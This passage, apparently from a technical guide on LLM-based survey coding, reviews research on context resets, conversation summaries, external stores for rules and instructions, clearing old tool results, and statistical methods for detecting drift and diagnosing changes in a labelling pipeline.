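When a user has given the requirements bit by bit, the application can repeat them. Laban and colleagues tested two ways to do this in their sharded conversations. RECAP adds a final message that restates every shard. SNOWBALL repeats all the earlier shards each time the user reveals a new one. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

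| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP recovered 44% of the performance lost between FULL and SHARDED, and SNOWBALL recovered 31%. For GPT-4o, RECAP recovered 52% and SNOWBALL recovered 18%. Laban and colleagues report a 15–20% benefit from SNOWBALL, which matches only the GPT-4o result.

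RECAP gives the model an extra attempt at problems it has not yet solved and relies on knowing which message is last, two advantages that a real application would lack. SNOWBALL works without that knowledge, but its messages get longer with every turn.

RECAP's last message contains the same information as CONCAT, but RECAP scored 18 and 14 points lower, probably because the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, was still in the context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to start a new conversation with the result.

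A survey team can follow this advice when it develops a coding scheme in a chat. Once the team has settled the rules, someone checks the consolidated version against the team's decisions, and the coding starts in new contexts that contain only that version.

### Resetting a conversation automatically

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automate the restart. Their method watches for a sudden rise in the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy. For the token at position i, the entropy is

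Hᵢ = −Σ Pᵢ(v) log Pᵢ(v)

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and compares it with the average for the previous reply. If the rise exceeds a threshold τ, it resets the conversation in three steps:

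1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt.
2. A new instance of the model, with no history, answers that prompt.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of Laban and colleagues' tasks. The average score was 67 with ERGO and 43 with SHARDED. GPT-4o scored 75.6 with ERGO, 51.4 with SHARDED, 57.4 with SNOWBALL and 66.3 with RECAP. It scored 79.2 in the paper's "FULL" condition, which gives all the shards in one message and so corresponds to CONCAT.

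The resets probably can't explain all of this gain. GPT-4o triggered about one reset per 51 user messages, and a conversation had about six messages, so only one conversation in eight or nine would have included a reset. Even if each of those resets had turned a complete failure into a success, they would have added only about 12 of the 24 points. The same mismatch appears for the other two GPT models. Resets could have been concentrated in a few tasks, but another likely cause is that Khalid and colleagues took the SHARDED scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning that condition.

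A comparison of different triggers is more informative, because only the timing of the resets differed. On database queries, Llama-3.1-8B gained 40 points with ERGO and 26 with a reset after every fifth message, but ERGO reset more than twice as often (96 times versus 44). On software calls, ERGO added 12.5 points with 41 resets, while fixed and random resets added 8.5 and 4.5 points with more resets. Each test used only 50 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

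Each reset requires two extra model calls. The method also needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface gave the researchers for only the 20 most likely tokens. A reset discards everything the assistant wrote, including any text the user wants to revise, and the rewriting step can lose details. Llama-3.1-8B had trouble rewriting prompts that contained whole tables, and its score for table captions fell from 13.3 to 12.3.

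Agent developers use a version of the reset that keeps more information, in which the old agent writes a handoff document with its progress and the next steps, and a new agent starts from it. In early tests by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not perform well enough on long tasks with compaction alone, so these resets became essential. The approach works only if the handoff document contains everything the next agent needs.

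### How much history real conversations need

Sharded tasks are artificial, because every message changes the same answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested shorter histories on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, on subjects such as coding, mathematics, business and creative writing. The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. From the second round onwards, each model answered the user's message with the full history and with four reduced versions:

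- Summaries: all the user's messages, with each earlier answer cut to one sentence by the model under test.
- Last exchange: only the previous user message and its answer.
- User messages only: a short placeholder in place of each earlier answer.
- No history: only the current message.

GPT-5, the judge, received the full conversation and two answers in random order, one written with the full history and one with a reduced version. It chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on quality and on staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models performed comparably with a reduced history and with the full one.

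| History kept | Comparable in quality | Comparable in staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries worked best and often beat the full history. A summary plus the last exchange used roughly an eighth of the context. Deleting everything made the answers clearly worse for all four models.

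"Comparable" is a generous standard here. It includes results significantly worse than those with the full history, as long as the confidence intervals for the two win rates were no more than ten percentage points apart.

The results also depend on an LLM judge. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The results also varied with how much of the conversation the judge was given. When it had only the user's earlier messages, answers written without the assistant's earlier replies often did as well as those written with the full history.

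A limit on answer length may have favoured the summaries too. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B only 2,048. According to the judge, some of their answers stopped partway. Summaries shortened the typical answer by about 25%, so more answers may have fitted within the limit. This can't explain the results for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek, which had no limit this tight.

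Short histories are often enough because many messages don't refer to anything earlier. An LLM classified 36.4% of the user messages as self-contained. Other messages depend on the exact wording of earlier ones. In one conversation, the assistant supplied references for a text and the user replied, "The second one is not working." A one-sentence summary of the assistant's answer would probably omit which reference came second.

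The study also gives examples of context pollution, its term for mistakes caused by earlier answers. In one, a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP and later asked for code to plot it with t-SNE. With the full history, the model carried a UMAP setting over into the t-SNE code, where it was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged such problems in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14%).

For the three most common types of problem, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. All 96 flagged problems disappeared. This is somewhat expected, because a model can't carry over code or a false claim that is no longer in its context. The researchers don't report how many problems would have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

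A classifier was trained to decide at each turn whether to keep the assistant's earlier answers. It preserved over 99% of the full history's performance but still used 87% of the tokens, while simple summaries saved far more tokens.

The harm from deleting everything isn't evidence against using fresh contexts in survey coding, where each response is a complete task. The success of summaries doesn't easily carry over to survey coding either, because the judge compared the general quality of two answers. An answer can have good general quality even when a summary has changed which code a borderline response would get.

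### Keeping state outside the context

Information that must stay exact is safer in a file or database than in a conversation. Webb recommends moving parameters, rules and decisions into versioned configuration files. When the team changes the code for delivery riders from 5 to 8, it edits one line. The next call contains only the new rule, while the version history still records the old one.

The pipeline then needs a way to fetch the right information. An exact lookup returns the entry stored under a given key, such as the definition of code 8. Similarity search turns texts into vectors and returns the entries closest to a query. Updating the model that produces the vectors or dividing the documents differently can change the results. Webb's rule is to avoid similarity search wherever an exact lookup will do. Webb's system did better with exact lookup, but no independent comparison confirms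 the size of the benefit.

A job description such as "I bring people food by bike" doesn't contain a key for exact lookup. If the list of occupations is too long to include in full, the pipeline may need similarity search to find candidate codes. The team can then keep the search model at one version and save the candidates with each result. If the right code isn't among the candidates, the labelling model may have no good option except "Other".

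A file can also be wrong or out of date, and an error in it affects every call. The model may have learned an older edition of the occupational classification in training. Webb advises stating the current information explicitly and checking that the model used it. For survey coding, a program can at least reject any code that isn't in the current edition.

### A separate store for standing instructions

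Users state some rules only in conversation, and compaction tends to lose these side constraints. Wang and colleagues built a store to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a list, which the software attaches to the summary when it compacts the history. The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived and the percentage of cases in which a model then chose the permitted one of two actions.

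| Type of context | Retained in summary | Retained in store | Permitted action, summary only | Permitted action, with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

With the store, the models chose the permitted action almost as often as when the researchers put the constraint right after the summary (94–98%). Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token context took from 0.03 seconds for research sessions with one user message to 13 seconds for chats with about 257.

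These results cover 15 constraints that the researchers wrote, and real instructions may be harder to recognise. The retention figures also don't measure how often the store picks up text that isn't a standing instruction. The basic method only adds to the list, so outdated instructions could accumulate. If a user first says to code riders as "Other" and later changes the code to 8, the store may keep both until a person or another program removes the old one.

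Wang and colleagues note that a model can still break a rule that is in its context. Ordinary software should enforce the rule instead where possible. For example, a program can refuse to delete an email until the user has clicked a button, whatever the model outputs.

### Clearing old tool results

Much of an agent's context consists of tool results, such as the contents of files and the output of searches. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes the oldest of these results. By default, it begins deleting when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. A placeholder replaces each deleted result, and the model's original tool call remains, so the context still shows that the model read a particular file. Developers can exempt chosen tools, and their own software keeps the full history.

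In Anthropic's internal evaluation of search agents, clearing old results improved performance by 29%. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model save notes to files, raised the improvement to 39%. In a test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe the tasks or the baseline score, so outsiders can't judge these percentages. Salle and colleagues found that adding clearing to compaction had almost no effect.

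When the feature deletes text near the beginning of a prompt, the cached copy of everything after it becomes useless, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to delete each time.

Anthropic recommends clearing results that the agent can fetch again. A file on disk usually qualifies, but a news page that changes daily doesn't. When the memory tool is active, the model receives a warning before clearing starts and can save what it needs. Saving preserves the information but creates another file that later runs may read.

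Deployed agents combine several of these methods. Claude Code uses compaction for long conversations and two memory systems to carry information between sessions. Anthropic considers compaction well suited to long tasks that produce files, but less suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. Coding a survey under detailed rules is a task of the second kind.

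Automatic features can also make a pipeline harder to audit. When OpenAI compacts a conversation on its servers, it returns the result encrypted, so a researcher can't read it to check whether a coding rule survived. Editing the history manually can also have side effects. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier turn can invalidate the saved reasoning in all later turns.

### The occupation-coding pipeline

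For the quarterly survey, these practices lead to a plain design with one call per response. Each call contains:

- the current coding rules from a versioned file, including "use 'Other' only if no category fits"
- the possible codes with their definitions, fetched by exact lookup where possible
- a few worked examples, the same for every response
- the survey response in the respondent's own words
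- the required answer format, such as a single code.

The pipeline stores everything else outside the context. A database holds the original responses, which nothing in the pipeline may overwrite. An ordinary program, not the model, checks each answer and writes the code to a separate table. It saves the complete prompt, rules version, model name and settings with each code, so a researcher can rerun any response or trace a strange code to its cause.

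Each call leaves out the codes given to other responses, the model's explanations from earlier calls, rules that have since been replaced, summaries of earlier sessions and the model's notes to itself. If an answer isn't a valid code, the program repeats the original call, because replying with an error message would keep the failed answer in the context.

If the team changes a rule halfway through, responses coded before and after the change are no longer comparable. The team can rerun the earlier ones under the new rule.

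The table matches each problem to a practice and rates the evidence that the practice works.

| Problem | Practice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts affect later ones | Fresh context for each item | Strong: the model never receives the earlier verdicts |
| Many items must share a conversation | Shuffle or mix them | Weak: one small experiment by Temkit, in which an overall shift remained |
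| Requirements are spread over many messages | Consolidate them and start a new conversation | Strong for simulated tasks: all 15 of Laban and colleagues' models did better with the requirements in one message |
| The conversation can't restart | Restate the requirements | Moderate: two older models recovered 18–52% of the loss |
| The model loses track at an unknown point | Reset when its uncertainty jumps | Weak: the gain that Khalid and colleagues report is larger than the resets seem able to explain |
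| A long chat carries too much text | Keep one-sentence summaries of earlier answers | Moderate for chat quality, based mainly on an LLM judge; untested for exact labels |
| Old rules compete with new ones | Keep the current rules in a versioned file | Moderate: Guo and colleagues' reminders of the current value helped all seven models, but no study tests the whole practice |
| Compaction drops standing instructions | Keep them in a separate store | Moderate to strong: over 90% retained in three settings, with constraints written by the researchers |
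| Old tool results fill the context | Clear those the agent can fetch again | Weak: mostly a provider's internal tests |

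## Detecting that the pipeline has changed

Even a well-designed pipeline can change, because the provider may update the model and someone will eventually edit the prompt. A survey team therefore needs to know how much its results vary when the pipeline stays the same, and to check regularly whether they have changed by more than that.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

Suppose the team runs P prompt variants R times each and averages the scores. If σ_prompt is the standard deviation between the variants' expected scores, and σ_run is the standard deviation between repeated runs of one variant, the variance of the average is

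σ²_prompt/P + σ²_run/(P·R)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across equivalent prompts (σ_prompt) and 2 points across runs of the same prompt (σ_run). Twenty runs of a single prompt leave an uncertainty of √(36 + 0.2) = 6.0 points, because repeating a prompt reduces only the second term. Ten prompts run twice each leave √(3.6 + 0.2) = 1.9 points. Twenty prompts run once each would leave 1.4 points, but the team would have to write twenty equivalent prompts and couldn't separate prompt variation from run variation.

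This uncertainty matters less when the team compares two quarters using the same prompt and model, because a constant error cancels out. The error may not cancel out if the model changes, because the new model can respond differently to the same wording.

Averaging over prompts is also safer than picking the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that, even with 200 test examples, the prompt with the most first-place finishes usually came first in no more than 60% of the comparisons.

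The formula leaves out variance from the choice of items and judges. Messing adds a term for each, divided by the number of items or judges, and further terms for interactions, such as when the effect of prompt wording depends on the judge. A small pilot study shows which terms are large. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

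On MMLU, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and only 2.7% from the prompts. But Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for a letter and so caused many replies to be cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Wording therefore had little effect on this test only when every prompt produced a readable answer.

### Estimating scores for many prompts

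Testing 100 prompts on 200 items takes 20,000 calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that runs a small share of these calls and estimates the results of the rest.

1. The program selects combinations so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often.
2. It fits a formula from educational testing, P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(βⱼ − θᵢ)), where θᵢ is the quality of prompt i and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j. A prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with β = 0 and a 50% chance on one with β = 1.
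3. For each prompt, it combines the observed results with the estimated probabilities for the items it skipped.
4. The resulting scores form a distribution, from which a researcher can read the median or the score of an unusually bad prompt.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompts with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two prompts in full. Its basic formula assumes that an item that is hard under one prompt is hard under all of them, so it can't represent two prompts that fail on different items. It is therefore better suited to estimating a range of scores than to predicting individual labels.

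Later methods save calls in other ways. *N²* (2025) estimates a model's distribution of scores on a task from similar models and tasks, and still worked when 30% of the pairs of models and tasks were missing. The method is more useful for comparing many models than for a team with one pipeline. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a budget between new tasks and repeated runs instead of between prompts. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a programming test, it gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

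### Reference sets

A reference set is a fixed set of items with known answers that the team reruns at intervals. Webb recommends one and calls it a "golden test set". In Webb's survey example, the team skipped the rerun because the provider had described its update as minor.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning the test set whenever the model, prompt template, retrieval method or document collection changes, and suggests including cases that have failed before. Providers don't announce every change, so a survey team should also rerun the set before and after coding each quarter's responses. Ordinary software alarms can't replace these reruns because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, an alarm based on error rates won't go off when a changed model still returns valid output.

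The reference items must not change. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, uses a checksum to detect edits to its test files and stores each version's predictions.

The set has to be large enough to reveal a change that matters. If the share of "Other" rises from p₁ to p₂ in two independent samples of n items, and p̄ is the average of the two shares, the test statistic is

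z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

For a rise from 3% to 12%, z is about 3.4 with 200 items and 1.7 with 50. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so with 50 items the team would be unsure whether anything had changed.

### Comparing each item with itself

This formula suits two quarters with different respondents. On a reference set, the team can use a stronger test because it runs the same items both times. McNemar's test counts only the items that changed. If b items moved into "Other" and c moved out,

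z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose "Other" rises from 6 to 14 of 200 reference items (3% to 7%). The test for independent samples gives a z of 1.8, which isn't significant. If nine items moved in and one moved out, the paired test gives a z of 8/√10 = 2.5. It leaves out the other 190 items, which removes the variation that comes from some items being easier to code than others. With so few changes, an exact test is safer, and it gives a p-value of 0.02.

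Pairing can't fully make up for a small set. On 50 items, a rise of nine percentage points means four or five changed labels. Even if five labels changed, all to "Other", the exact p-value would be 0.06.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for a set of 164 programming problems. Two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them, and by 8 points for a paired test. Averaging several answers per problem in the paired test lowers this to 2 to 4 points. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are similar, as they often are before and after an update.

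A paired test on the share of "Other" can still miss a serious change. If 15 items move into "Other" and 15 move out, the share stays the same and z is 0, although 30 items have different codes. The team should therefore also count all the items whose codes changed and compare that count with the number that differ between two runs of the unchanged pipeline. If 6 of 200 codes normally differ between runs and 30 differ after an update, the update has probably affected how individual items are coded.

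Detecting that a pipeline has changed requires keeping the result for each item. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that the number of test configurations that pass can stay the same while one gets worse and another improves.

### Repeated checks and changing judges

Frequent testing produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, 20 independent checks of an unchanged pipeline have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitor that repeats a z-test after every new observation. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed.

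Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each observation. If nothing has changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the stake reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks.

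Li applied this method to pipelines in which an LLM judge scores the output. A falling score could mean that the output has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. To tell these apart, Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. Because the answers and human ratings stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

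In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs when it had 200 rated answers and one was rescored after every fifth item, but in only 4 when it had 50 answers and one was rescored after every twentieth. Even the setup with 200 answers typically needed about 500 items to detect the change, and on a second dataset, of text summaries, it missed the change in 10 of 60 runs.

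The monitor never attributed this change to the pipeline, but that is partly because it checked only for falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. In a harder test with a stricter judge prompt, Li's method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

### Checking whether the model has changed

Some methods test only whether the provider has changed the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the answer to such a prompt varies between calls. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

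The researchers found border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced different answers. They recorded 50 answers to each border input, then collected three more per input every day. Even when nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would cause many false alarms. They therefore averaged over five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

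Over 23 days, they found such shifts on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which happened when the company redirected a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year.

A broken tie doesn't show that any survey code has changed. The method also relies on a low temperature, which many current models don't accept. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents this kind of monitoring as a complement to tests of specific abilities, which are usually expensive to run across many models. A quarterly survey can afford such tests. If each of 200 reference items takes 2,100 input tokens at $3 per million, a full run costs about $1.26 plus the cost of output tokens.

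### Prompt edits as configuration changes

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* workshop, ICLR 2026) argues that teams should handle a prompt edit like any other change to a system's configuration. Teams often treat these edits as harmless tidying.

Zhu saved the outputs from each prompt variant, then the scores a particular version of a judge gave them, then the processed records and summary tables built from those scores. No step alters the results of an earlier one, so a reader can trace any average back to the original outputs, and a new judge can score exactly the same text.

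The prompts required an answer in three sections. Three LLM judges each scored eight outputs from each of the other two providers' models, giving 48 verdicts per condition. The judges found the format broken in 8 verdicts when the prompt stated it explicitly and in 34 when the prompt only implied it. The average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Software that expects three sections would fail on outputs that break the format. However, removing an explicit instruction also removes information about the task, so this isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

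Changing the judge's prompt had an even larger effect on one group of eight outputs, which ChatGPT had scored for Gemini. The outputs stayed the same.

| Version of the judge prompt | Outputs with a broken format | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

These eight outputs show that this can happen, but they are too few to show how often. The result also casts doubt on the study's count of 34 broken formats, which depends on the version of the judge. An ordinary program could check for three sections without a judge.

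Zhu recommends fixing the versions of both prompts and never combining scores from different judge versions. A team should try an edited prompt on a small share of the work first, and decide in advance which results would make it return to the old prompt. The team should also look at the worst-performing group of outputs, because an acceptable average can hide a group that fails completely.

### What to record for each call

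To replay a call, a researcher needs everything that went into it. The log should contain:

- the item's identifier and original text
- the complete request in the order sent, including instructions, history, retrieved documents and tool definitions
- the versions of the prompt template, coding rules and search model
- the provider, the model name requested, the model name returned and any system fingerprint
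- all settings, including those left at their defaults where the provider documents them
- the time, the run and the item's position in the run
- the raw reply, the reason it ended and the number of tokens
- the final code and the version of the program that extracted it
- any failed attempts before the final reply
- the judge's model, prompt version and reply, if there is a judge.

The raw reply matters because a new extraction rule can change the codes even when the model's answers stay the same. A replay recreates the input but may not reproduce the output, since identical calls can give different answers.

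A summary of each run makes slow changes easier to see. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, permanently records the judge's identity, the mean and median scores, and the share of results that triggered an alert after every run. It then compares the new run with baselines from two windows of past runs.

### Finding the cause

When the share of "Other" results rises from 3% to 12%, Webb's diagnostic guide recommends rerunning the reference set and comparing the model version with the last one the team validated. If the team has saved its calls, it can diagnose the problem more fully by changing one part of the pipeline at a time, starting with the easiest check.

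1. **Extraction.** Run the current extraction program on the third quarter's saved replies. If it now produces more "Other" codes, the program has changed. This needs no model calls.
2. **Chance.** Send a sample of the fourth quarter's requests twice more without changing anything. The number of codes that differ between the two runs is the normal variation for the later steps.
3. **Model or service.** Send the third quarter's saved requests to the current model. The wording, history and items are the same as before, so if the codes differ from the saved ones by more than normal variation, the model or the way the provider runs it has changed. If the old snapshot is still available, it should reproduce the old results.
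4. **Wording.** Take the fourth quarter's requests and replace only the instructions with the third quarter's version.
5. **History.** Send the fourth quarter's requests again with the history removed, keeping the instructions and the item. If the share of "Other" falls, the accumulated text contributed to the rise.
6. **The responses themselves.** If none of these steps explains the rise, have people code a random sample from both quarters without telling them which quarter each response came from. If they also use "Other" more often for the fourth quarter, the responses have probably changed.

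Two changes can also have a larger effect together than separately. Suppose the same responses produce these shares of "Other":

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3% | 4% |
| New model | 5% | 12% |

In the old pipeline, the new prompt alone adds one point and the new model alone adds two, which leaves six of the nine points unexplained. In the new pipeline, restoring only the old prompt removes seven points and restoring only the old model removes eight. The team should therefore test each change in both directions before blaming a single cause.

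### What a reference set in fresh contexts misses

A reference set that gives each item a fresh context can't detect drift caused by conversation history. If the real pipeline codes 500 responses in one conversation, the model codes the reference items without the earlier verdicts, outdated rules or summaries that affect response 400. The set could give perfect results every week while the later codes in every run were wrong. Similarly, a test that starts without an agent's notes can't detect drift caused by those notes.

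To test whether the saved history affects the answers, the team can copy it at several points in a run, add a reference item to each copy, and record the answer. Each copy is then discarded so that the test item never enters the real conversation. Comparing these answers with those from a fresh context shows how large the effect is at each point. For an agent, the copy must also include the agent's files.

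A reference set also can't reveal faults that don't affect its items. If a change affects 1% of responses at random, a set of 200 items has a 13% chance of producing no affected responses. A fault that begins and ends between two reruns will go unnoticed too.

A fixed set also lacks occupations that appeared after the team assembled it, so the pipeline could code every reference item correctly and still put a new kind of work in the wrong category. The team can add recent human-coded responses, but it should keep reporting results for the original items separately so that changes to the reference set aren't mistaken for changes in the pipeline.
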